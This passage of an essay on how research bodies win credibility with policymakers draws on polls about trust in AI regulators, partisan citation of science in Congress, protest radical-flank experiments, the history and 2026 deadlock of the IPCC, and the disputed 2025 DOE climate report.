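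Independent experts did well when pollsters offered them as an answer. Sargent and colleagues offered neither independent experts nor universities. They treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of the people who chose it may have wanted an answer that wasn't listed. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute reports that 69% of people included international bodies, or AI researchers at universities or non-profits, among their most trusted sources. Non-profits are relevant here because many outsider-led bodies are non-profits and few are universities. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its figures on support for regulation deserve some suspicion, but it had less obvious reason to favour universities over other sources.

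A university affiliation probably still makes researchers more credible. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 38% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, compared with 27% for the presidency, 20% for technology companies and 9% for Congress.

Trust in government also depends on who is governing. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president. If so, a research body that relies on official access for its credibility will lose the trust of one half of the public and gain that of the other whenever the governing party changes. Official backing also adds more credibility in some countries than in others. According to Stanford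 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

Industry ties are a separate worry. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. People clearly consider who stands to gain. But a company's proposal for regulating itself is easy to distrust, and Verasight did not randomly vary the source of a proposal. The poll therefore does not measure how much trust an outside evaluator loses by disclosing that an AI company pays it or gives it access to models.

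I would put more weight on the 56% who told Verasight that they didn't know enough to choose.

Most people have no firm opinion of any particular AI organization, so its reputation depends largely on what specialists, journalists and politicians say about it.

### How Congress and the think tanks cite science

American politicians cite science far more than they used to, and the two parties mostly cite different science. In *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, a draft of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024) traced the scientific references in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. In their data, the share of policy documents that cited at least one scientific paper rose from about 5% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2020.

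Furnas and colleagues found that committee documents were more likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee, with an odds ratio of nearly 1.8. They word this as "nearly 1.8 times more likely", which mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of a committee's documents cite science under Republicans, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies about 17% under Democrats. The odds ratio for left-leaning think tanks compared with right-leaning ones was above 5. If 10% of right-leaning think tanks' documents cited science, a ratio of 5 would imply about 36% for left-leaning ones.

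Furnas and colleagues also followed the same committees through changes of control. Committees that passed from Republicans to Democrats cited science 188 more times, on average, in the next two-year Congress. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents with very similar content, so the parties' focus on different subjects does not fully explain it.

Only 5.5% of the papers that committees cited had citations under both parties. That figure is low partly because a paper with a single citation can't be shared. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, therefore looked only at papers with at least two citations from Congress or the think tanks. Both sides had cited 6.7% of these, compared with about 14.1% expected if party had played no role. The shortfall was greatest in computer science and the humanities,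 where shared citations were only 20–25% of the expected rate. In economics, they were roughly half the expected rate.

The papers that both parties cite tend to be older and unusually prominent among scientists. Furnas and Wang think this fits a pattern in which the parties converge on a paper after the evidence has built up. That is discouraging for research on catastrophic risks, where evidence builds up slowly or not at all. It is even more discouraging for research on AI risks, where a paper may be out of date before it is old enough for both parties to cite.

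Democrats trust scientists more than Republicans do, in line with the difference in their citations. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 political elites and public servants, the kind of people who draft policy documents. Among them, 96.0% of the Democrats and 63.7% of the Republicans trusted scientists at least partially to create accurate and unbiased knowledge. The gap was wider for complete trust, which 44.1% of the Democrats and 9.9% of the Republicans reported. The National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific advisers, were rated very trustworthy by 61.2% of the Democrats and 22.8% of the Republicans. Elites in both parties trusted scientists more than their own voters did, so anyone who judges legislators by polls of the public will underestimate their trust in scientists.

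### Why a citation is weak evidence of influence

A committee report may cite a paper because it changed a legislator's mind or because she wanted support for a decision she had already made. Furnas and colleagues call the first use of science substantive and the second strategic, and they acknowledge that counting citations cannot separate the two. The extra citations under Democratic control might mean that Democrats learn more from science, or that they find it more useful in an argument with people who respect it.

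Hearings add a further problem, because the majority party chooses most of the witnesses whose testimony appears in the published record. *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016* notes that politicians use testimony to signal support for ideas as well as to inform their colleagues. It also found that economists dominated the social scientists who testified, perhaps because their arguments suit the way policymakers already think.

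Citations also miss much of the influence that research has. When the Office of Technology Assessment modelled clean air proposals for committee staff, its work could have changed a clause even if nobody cited it. Showing influence requires something like drafts of a bill from before and after a briefing, and preferably a staff member's account of why the wording changed.

Furnas and Wang found that think tank documents citing science used by both sides received 36.9% more citations in later policy documents than those citing only one side's science. The difference was 65.0% for right-leaning think tanks and 25.6% for left-leaning ones. This pattern might help a research body get a hearing. The estimates compare documents from the same think tank, so the pattern isn't just a result of famous think tanks being more careful. But a think tank may still put its best-known evidence into the reports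 it promotes hardest, and Furnas and Wang do not claim that citing science used by both sides causes the extra citations.

Interviews give more direct evidence of how legislators decide whom to believe. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews about health policy with people in the California legislature. Interviewees said that the committees' research was less credible because party leaders appointed the research staff and the staff included partisan recommendations in their analyses. One said, "Just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan." Another, a research staff member without scientific training, said that the staff don't use research they can't digest, "so lobbyists are really helpful".

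Official access had not made these researchers credible even to their own colleagues. The lobbyists were useful because they explained things, though nobody thought they were neutral. Cash and colleagues saw go-betweens do the same work of translation for farmers in Nebraska. A body with no official access can do it just as well if someone is willing to talk to it.

### Do radicals help moderates?

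A group that officials refuse to meet might still affect the groups they do meet. The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate groups caused by a radical group with similar aims. It is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984 and argued that the more radical black organisations of the 1960s had led white donors to give more money to the moderate ones. Historical cases like this are hard to interpret, because the moderates' success may also lead radicals to turn to disruption.

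Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by varying a group's tactics and its demands separately in two online experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals. The group either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, in which activists blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood, and some advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group. The second experiment used climate groups and had 1,656 participants. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

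Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they greatly reduced support for the group that made them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment.

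Participants read about the two groups one after the other, and Simpson and colleagues admit that this may have increased the contrast between them. Outside an experiment, people may hear about the radicals months before they hear about the moderates, or may never hear about the moderates.

A British study tested the effect on a real campaign. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research group, had the pollster YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after, and Ostarek and colleagues published the results in 2024. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. A one-point rise in awareness went with a 0.09-point rise in support. Overall public support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

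Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative but not statistically significant, and there were weak signs that people already sceptical of climate action became more so. The UN climate conference took place during the same weeks, so people who followed the news closely would have heard more about the conference, the blockade and Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that general interest in the climate should then have raised the same people's support for climate policies, and it did not. This is reasonable, but the study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest.

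The largest experiment found no such effect. For *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, the blocking of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme actions reduced support for both the activists and climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not make a more moderate group more popular. Other experiments also found that disruptive activists make themselves unpopular, but not that they harm their cause. Joly found that obstructive protest had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals, and Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain.

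These studies suggest that radical tactics might have a small positive effect in some settings, but they give no reason to expect one from radical demands. The distinction matters for catastrophic risk research because most of its radicals make radical demands through ordinary means. An institute that wants a worldwide ban on a technology, for example, usually argues for it in papers and interviews. Simpson and colleagues tested whether radical demands increase public support for milder positions by making them look moderate, and found no such effect. A legislator might still accept a milder proposal, such as a safety testing requirement, to head off a ban, but none of these experiments measured bargaining.

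Opponents can also try to associate the moderates with the radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect this to weaken a positive effect and possibly reverse it. AI research bodies have faced some of this in the political campaign against effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that funds much of their work.

### From scientists and protesters to institutes

The evidence on think tanks applies best here, because think tanks write for legislators and the citations come from real documents. But Furnas and colleagues chose think tanks with a known ideology. Both parties might read the work of a body they regard as neutral, as they did with the Office of Technology Assessment, or neither might use it much.

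Kotcher's experiment applies less well to institutes. Dave Wilson was a stranger with one Facebook post, no funders and no enemies. An institute publishes under the same name for years, so a critic can gather and present its positions, its donors and its staff's careless remarks. Unlike Wilson, an institute can also let one researcher argue for a policy while taking no position itself, although outsiders may not notice the difference.

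The protest studies are the least applicable to research institutes. They measure whether members of the public like a group, whereas a research institute mostly needs a few hundred officials and specialists to believe its findings. Those readers know the field, deal with the same institutes repeatedly and can ask for the data. A famous name may therefore sway them less than it sways survey respondents, or it may sway them more, because they have time to read only a few of the reports they receive. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving legislative staff the same AI safety report under the name of a university, a government institute or a non-profit with company funding, and comparing how many act on each version.

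## Why did governments replace a small expert climate panel with their own?

Two bodies with different structures advised governments on climate change within a few years of each other, which allows a rough comparison. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, founded in 1986, had six eminent members and last met in 1990. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has governments as its members and still operates. Insiders led both, and the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin sat on the advisory group before becoming the panel's first chairman. A difference in the leaders' scientific standing therefore can't explain why only the panel lasted.

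### What the scientists said at Villach

In October 1985 climate scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), an association of national weather services, hosted the meeting with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation. According to *International Cooperation* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), what excited the participants most was new calculations suggesting that methane and several other gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide. Changes expected in a century would then come twice as fast, within the scientists' own lifetimes.

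Bolin wrote the conference's 500-page report, which warned that the first half of the 21st century could bring a temperature rise "greater than any in man's history". The scientists urged governments to take this into account in their economic policies and in controlling emissions, and suggested they consider an international convention.

Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, argues that Villach produced new policy advice but changed the scientific conclusions little, despite the excitement about methane. The scientists emphasized certain facts more, and they saw an opportunity because countries had just signed a convention to protect the ozone layer. Because they attended as individuals, they could give blunt advice without clearing the text with a ministry, but no government had a stake in the result.

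### Six experts without a budget

The three sponsors set up the advisory group in July 1986, and each named two members. Besides Bolin, the group included the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, who later won a Nobel Prize, and Gordon Goodman, who ran the Beijer Institute in Stockholm. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, reports that Bolin had doubts about the group from the start "because it had no money and no muscle". The group had no formal duty to report to anyone, not even its sponsors' governing bodies.

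Goodman eventually got money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, for two linked workshops in 1987, at Villach in September and at Bellagio in Italy in November. Many of the group's members were too busy with other commitments to shape the workshops. The two dozen or so people at Bellagio included politicians and policy experts as well as scientists. They proposed that the world should warm by no more than 0.1°C per decade and that the sea should rise by no more than 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. Some participants preferred a limit of 2°C on total warming since pre-industrial times.

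Agrawala objects that these targets did not come from the officially mandated group, although the workshops took place under its name. He also objects that scientists had no special competence to decide how much climate change is tolerable. Researchers may be able to find thresholds for particular ecosystems, but he thought the basis for a single threshold covering all of nature and society was still questionable ten years later. The sea level target, a rise of 50 millimetres per decade, amounts to half a metre in a century. People on a low coral island might find that intolerable while people in a mountainous country might hardly notice it, and measurement cannot settle whose view should count.

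This is a good objection to scientists choosing the target on their own, but it doesn't show that they chose a bad one. In 2015 governments made the value judgement themselves when they agreed in Paris to keep warming "well below 2C", close to what some people at Bellagio had wanted. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the IPCC's 2013–14 reports have received credit for informing that goal.

In June 1988 a conference in Toronto went further and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, a figure that a small group of energy experts had proposed. By 2005 emissions had risen by more than a third. The advisory group had suggested the Toronto conference at Bellagio, but the missed target doesn't seem to reflect only on the small-group approach, because the IPCC was also advising governments for nearly all of those seventeen years.

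### Why Washington wanted governments in charge

The WMO's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987, a few months before the workshops that led to the Bellagio targets and a year before the Toronto declaration. Agrawala uses these dates to show that governments could not have created the IPCC in reaction to either. Conservatives in the US administration may well have feared, as the AIP history says, that the advisory group would stimulate strong environmentalist statements, but the targets did not yet exist when the council made its request.

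The process began with Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who directed UNEP. He had just helped to negotiate the ozone convention and wanted a similar one for the climate. After Villach he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action. An inter-agency board discussed the letter in 1986, but the agencies disagreed about almost everything.

The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because "it was not prepared by government officials", according to an earlier study quoted in Skodvin's *Origin and Design*. Agrawala suspects that rivalry also played a part. The department was preparing its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists, and its officials had promoted that assessment at Villach with little success. The White House thought the evidence was too inconclusive to justify expensive policies. The Environmental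 Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first.

An intergovernmental assessment gave the Energy Department official experts and the White House time. For the agencies that wanted a convention, it involved foreign governments in preparing for one. It also kept Tolba from controlling climate policy. He had alienated some of Washington's Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations, and American officials did not want him to run climate policy the same way.

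Historians disagree about how hostile the panel's design was. Skodvin thinks one likely American motive was to control any decision to act. The United States chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses and reportedly used the position to argue that nothing further was urgent. The AIP history goes further, calling the Reagan administration the panel's "principal architect" and saying that the rule requiring every government's consent was meant to paralyse the panel. By comparison, parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone could take some decisions by a two-thirds majority.

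Agrawala argues that the panel came out of a bargain among agencies. This fits the evidence better than the idea that it was designed to cause paralysis, because two of the agencies wanted it to lead to a treaty. But he admits that much of the drafting in Washington is "still shrouded in mystery", so the intent remains uncertain.

The WMO wrote to governments in March 1988, and the IPCC held its first session that November, with Bolin as chair. Britain led the working group on science, the Soviet Union led the one on impacts, and the United States led the one on responses.

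### Could the small group have done the job?

Agrawala tests whether the IPCC was needed by considering the alternatives. One was to begin negotiating a convention immediately after Villach. The science was at least as strong as it had been for ozone when countries signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than it had been for acid rain when they signed a treaty in 1979. But in both cases a group of influential governments already wanted an agreement. No such group existed for climate in 1985, and a serious response threatened the energy supply of entire economies.

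The sponsors could also have relied on the advisory group. One observer compared its members to "a group of private consultants" for the heads of the three sponsoring organisations. The officials who would have to design and carry out any policy knew little about the group's work and had almost no say in it.

Governments could not have set up something like the IPCC much earlier. Expert panels had existed under UN mandates since the mid-1970s, but the science was then too sketchy to interest policymakers. Agrawala puts the earliest realistic date just after Villach, so in hindsight the sponsors could have skipped the advisory group.

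The group's sponsors could easily have given it a budget, a clear mandate and a duty to report, but a hundred governments would still not have felt that the conclusions of six people were partly their own. When a colleague doubted that the world needed another assessment, Bolin replied that many developing countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". In a 1999 article on the advisory group, Agrawala concluded that it had innovated quickly but lost scientific and political support. The Bellagio targets illustrate both the innovation and the loss of support.

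Nobody tried a well-funded expert panel on the climate, so Agrawala's argument depends heavily on the comparison with ozone. In the 1980s, fairly small, informal groups of scientists assessed the ozone layer without much government involvement, and treaties followed. Agrawala thinks this could not have worked for the climate because the chemicals that damage ozone matter far less to an economy than energy does. He had worked as an analyst for one of the IPCC's working groups, so he may have been inclined to find the panel necessary. Still, the comparison suggests that a small group of experts can be enough, but only if some powerful governments already want to act and most of the others can afford the remedy.

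### How the IPCC gets governments to accept its reports

IPCC authors assess what other scientists have published, and the panel does no research of its own. Each assessment cycle takes about six or seven years, and governments have a role at nearly every stage.

Governments first decide which reports they want, elect the scientists who will lead the work and approve an outline. Governments and other organisations then nominate authors, and the leaders of each working group choose among them. Skodvin points out that scientific merit is therefore not necessarily the main criterion. The 1993 rules required every chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and two scientists to lead each working group jointly, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

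Authors spend about a year and a half to two years writing drafts. Experts comment on one draft, then governments and experts comment on the next. For the 1995 report on impacts, 20 to 60 experts reviewed each chapter, and the 700 reviewers came from 58 countries, a scale of review that no scientific journal matches.

The IPCC had few of these rules at first, and in 1990 its reviewers relied mostly on scientific custom. As treaty negotiations approached, lobbyists for the American fossil fuel industry began attacking the process, and the panel formalised its procedures in response. During the second assessment, lobbyists exploited the new rules by submitting the same comments several times, as individual experts, through organisations and as part of the official US review. Reviewers who agreed with a draft seldom said so, which made the few critics look more numerous than they were.

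Finally, delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers, a short document that most officials read instead of the full report. Approval means that governments and authors go through the summary line by line (IPCC, 2024). Governments accept the full report without negotiating its sentences, which means they agree that it gives "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, reports that governments may get the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

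Government scrutiny can catch value judgements that experts have presented as technical. In a chapter for the second assessment, economists calculated the social cost of climate change by valuing a life at $1.5 million in a rich country and $150,000 in a developing one. Agrawala reports that governments refused to approve the working group's report in July 1995, the first time this had happened. The chapter had gone through expert review, but its authors decided how to deal with the comments, and a like-minded team could ignore most of them. Participants in the Bellagio workshops had made a similar kind of judgement, and nobody there had the authority to require changes to it.

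Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the IPCC's first session in 1988. That number rose to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. The panel spent about half of its annual trust fund on travel for experts from developing countries. Brazil and Mexico were still suspicious of the early IPCC, and successfully pressed for treaty negotiations under the UN General Assembly instead.

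The IPCC also influenced the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired them, told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have signed the convention without the panel. He thought taking part in the panel had educated officials who might otherwise have stayed away. Agrawala treats Ripert as a disinterested witness, though Ripert had also chaired an IPCC committee. His statement is still better evidence of influence than most research bodies can offer, because he was in a position to know what had persuaded the negotiators.

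De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, considers government endorsement a key part of the IPCC's perceived success, because approving the summaries makes member states active participants. Hughes (2025), in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, writes that the IPCC has become a model for panels on biodiversity and chemical pollution, and that some researchers want a similar body for digital technologies.

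### What the caution costs

A text that every government must accept is likely to be mild. Small island states want strong language about rising seas, while oil producers want more about uncertainty. Developing countries want to stress that rich countries caused most past emissions, and rich countries prefer to discuss future ones. These points can all be true, so the delegates argue about emphasis. The session that approved the first assessment, in Sundsvall, Sweden, in 1990, ended a day late at four in the morning, with delegates crowded at the front shouting at each other, according to a British diplomat.

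Critics say that governments remove important facts from the summaries. The Club of Rome, an environmental think tank, complains that Saudi Arabia vetoed a recent summary's statement that burning fossil fuels was the main cause of global warming. The underlying chapters are still available, but few politicians read them.

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They cited studies finding that the IPCC's scientific reports had underestimated some important features of global warming, and noted that overestimates were less common. They attributed this more to scientists' values than to politics. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they may require more evidence before accepting an alarming result than a reassuring one.

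If Brysse and colleagues are right, taking governments out of the process would not make the reports much bolder. One of their examples was the prediction of ozone loss over the Arctic, which scientists assessed without the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The experts at Bellagio were not timid, but they were recommending policies, and a scientist can demand drastic action while making cautious predictions.

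The AIP history gives another reason to doubt that governments do most of the softening. The Sundsvall meeting avoided complete deadlock only by accepting the working groups' summaries as they stood. The scientists had enough prestige to block changes that would have made their statements meaningless. Guston expected this balance in a boundary organization. Governments could withhold their approval, but they would have had no use for a summary that the scientists disowned.

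Agrawala replies to the charge that the IPCC was too cautious by arguing that its modest statements were easier to defend than those from Bellagio, and that a few of them had large effects anyway. In 1995 its summary of the science referred to "a discernible human influence" on the climate. The chief American negotiator used that line to argue that it was time to stop debating the science and agree to a binding treaty. The line was influential partly because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had accepted it.

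This reply works better for the main findings than for catastrophic risks. Agreement among nearly everyone is a good test of whether the planet is warming, but a poor way to find out about unlikely disasters, such as the sudden collapse of an ice sheet, because the evidence for them is thin and only some specialists take them seriously. A panel that reports what all its members can accept will tend to say least about the worst outcomes.

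Agrawala proposed letting a large majority of governments approve the summaries, so that one or two could no longer hold up everyone else. He doubted that governments would give up a power they had got used to, and they have not done so.

### The deadlock of 2026

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, the government that had done most to create the IPCC, to leave it and dozens of other international organisations. The IPCC carried on, and an American, Ko Barrett, was still its interim secretary when it prepared for its October meeting. This supports the prediction that a body with several independent backers can survive the loss of one, even a very large one. By then, though, the panel's remaining members had become a greater danger to its work than the American withdrawal.

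The dispute is about when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, on the science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second one ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports published by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that authors and reviewers need more time, especially in developing countries.

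At Addis Ababa in October, governments failed to agree for the sixth meeting in a row. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that were left on the table:

| Option | Science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
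| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Nobody is proposing to delay the report on the science by more than a month. The fastest and slowest dates for the last report are only ten months apart, but the stocktake falls between them. Even on the fastest schedule, only one of the three reports would be ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

India told the meeting that its position came from concern about "the meaningful participation of developing countries' scientific communities", a complaint as old as the panel. But the least developed countries want the faster timetable, even though they presumably have the fewest scientists and officials to spare for reviewing drafts. Saudi Arabia and Russia may want the report on cutting emissions to arrive too late because they sell a great deal of oil and gas, though that motive fits Kenya much less well.

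According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting, governments also could not agree on a budget for the rest of the cycle, which left the panel in a "serious funding crisis". Some countries opposed budget proposals because they thought the spending plans favoured one timetable. Part of the problem, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained, was that without an agreed budget the secretariat "is not allowed to use the money it has" for meetings or everyday work.

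Governments met online again in December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on the 4th. In the press release, the IPCC's chairman, Jim Skea, called the result an encouraging sign of the panel's resilience. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on the science, called the release "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said work could continue, but only under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting describes the budget as partial and quotes Skea calling it a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice".

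The meeting also prompted a new complaint about participation. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part online. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

### When every member can say no

Accountability to governments gave the IPCC an authority that the advisory group never had, but it also nearly halted the IPCC's work in 2026. When delegates dispute a sentence in a summary, the authors are in the room to point to the evidence, and a delegate who objects is expected to give a reason that a scientist would recognise. But a dispute over a timetable or a budget has no scientific answer. Skea could lay out options and warn of the consequences, but his standing as a scientist gave him no means of settling such a dispute, and he told the Addis Ababa meeting that the decision "rests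 with the Panel".

The deadlock therefore fits Miller's view that a body serving many governments will argue mostly about who takes part and who decides. It also adds a condition to the theory of boundary organizations. Several independent backers protect an organization only if the willing ones can keep supporting it when another objects. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which depended on Congress alone, the IPCC has enough backers to survive the departure of the United States. But it needs the agreement of all its remaining backers, so any one of them can stop it.

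Governments could keep their say over the summaries and still decide budgets and timetables by a large majority. But the countries with the most to lose from such a change would have to allow it. Delay also suits the countries that want the later reports to come out after the stocktake. In April Skea said that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026. Governments have now put off the question until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, so those countries may get their way without persuading the others.

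## Can official backing make up for missing scientific standing?

The scientists who wrote the IPCC's reports had enough prestige to resist governments. A government that picks its own scientists avoids that resistance. Twice, a small group with allies in Washington has disputed what most climate researchers believe. The founders of the George C. Marshall Institute were famous for work in other fields. The members of the Energy Department's Climate Working Group worked on climate itself, but most of their colleagues thought they were wrong.

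### Eminent physicists at the White House

Three physicists founded the Marshall Institute in 1984, at first to defend President Reagan's planned missile shield. Frederick Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Robert Jastrow had set up the NASA institute where James Hansen later modelled the climate. William Nierenberg ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and knew the subject from chairing an Academy committee on carbon dioxide. But none of the three had built his reputation on climate research.

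The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the institute's 1989 report on global warming in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The institute accepted that the world had warmed but blamed mainly the sun, because much of the warming came before 1940, when emissions were still low. According to Oreskes and Conway, the institute supported this with one part of a graph by Hansen's team and left out the part in which carbon dioxide, volcanoes and the sun together matched the temperature record. The institute briefed White House staff, who took the report seriously. The IPCC considered the argument about the sun in 1990 and rejected it.

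William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter, who later ran the institute, objected that the book attacks the integrity of three distinguished men on little evidence. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepted most of its facts but thought Oreskes and Conway were wrong to assume that policy would have followed the science if nobody had spread doubt. Grundmann's objection is better, because the White House was already reluctant to act before the report appeared. The report may only have given officials another argument for what they wanted to do anyway.

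### Five phone calls

In late March 2025 Chris Wright, the new energy secretary and a former fracking executive, started phoning researchers to ask for a climate study. He recruited Roy Spencer and John Christy, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and Judith Curry, an emerita professor at Georgia Tech. The others were Steven Koonin, a former chief scientist of BP who had served in the Obama administration, and the Canadian economist Ross McKitrick. All five had spent years questioning mainstream climate science, according to *How Chris Wright recruited a team to upend climate science* (Storrow, 2025). In 2017 the conservative Heartland Institute had put four of them on a list of sceptics for a proposed "red team" that would argue against mainstream scientists.

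Travis Fisher, an energy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes in *Why I Helped Organize the Department of Energy's Climate Report* that the plan was to change the debate "by confronting the gatekeepers head-on". Fisher coordinated the report, which he says its five authors produced in two months. He points out that all five had doctorates and had published on climate for decades.

The department released the 141-page report on 29 July 2025, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks depended on that finding. The report accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but questioned the accuracy of climate models, the threat from rising seas and the link between emissions and extreme weather. Storrow's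 colleagues counted 16 citations of the report in the EPA's proposal.

### What other scientists thought of the report

Eight Energy Department reviewers had already seen a draft. Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, describes their comments, which became public through a lawsuit. One reviewer called the criticism of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". Another objected to Wright's foreword, in which he criticised the media for distorting the science and then declared that climate change "is not the greatest threat facing humanity". The reviewer thought it hypocritical to make this value judgement without labelling it as one. The reviewers worked for Wright, so it is hard to dismiss them as his political opponents.

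DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026) reports that the reviewers had two business days and that the authors spent a day and a half on the reviewers' comments. Fisher asked the authors to keep the page numbers of their May draft because the EPA planned to cite it. In *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* (Duffy, 2026), a former Biden White House science official counts 29 places where reviewers called the text misleading. The authors changed nine. McKitrick told Waldman that they went through all the comments carefully and revised the draft accordingly. Both accounts may be accurate, since an author can read a comment carefully and still reject it.

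More than 85 outside scientists then wrote a 435-page rebuttal, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Its editors, Dessler and Kopp, write that the evidence of danger has grown stronger since 2009 and that the DOE report "fails to adequately represent this reality". Michigan Public's *Dozens of scientists find errors in a new Energy Department climate report* gives drought as one example. The DOE group found no evidence of worse "meteorological" drought, which means only low rainfall. The critics replied that heat and evaporation also cause and worsen droughts, and that many studies show climate change having this effect.

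Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, complained that the group had taken a single figure from the supplementary material of his 2019 paper to criticise climate models. It had not mentioned his main conclusion, that old models had performed quite well. Curry replied that the group was making a different point and found his graph informative. Researchers may reuse a graph, but readers of a survey of the evidence would want to know that it came from a paper with the opposite conclusion.

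Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, also noted that scientists who commented for Carbon Brief had labelled nearly all the disputed passages "misleading", and that the factual errors they found were mostly misspelled names and faulty references. This is a partial defence at best, because a summary of research can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true, and some of the department's own reviewers had marked passages as factually incorrect.

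The economist Richard Tol, who Spencer had thought was on "our side", told Curry that the report was "not your best work" and joined the rebuttal. The American Meteorological Society also criticised the report. So, as the idea of thresholds predicts, the group's official backing did not win over other researchers.

### How the authors defend their work

McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, insists that the group that wrote the report demanded and received complete editorial independence. He writes that nobody asked the group for policy advice and that it had no part in the EPA's work on the endangerment finding. He also considers its process more open than that of the IPCC, which keeps drafts and reviewers' comments confidential until publication. The group had planned to let the public see comments on its report before it answered them.

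The plan for public comment was open, but it came late. The public did not know the group existed until 29 July, and by then the EPA had already used the group's work.

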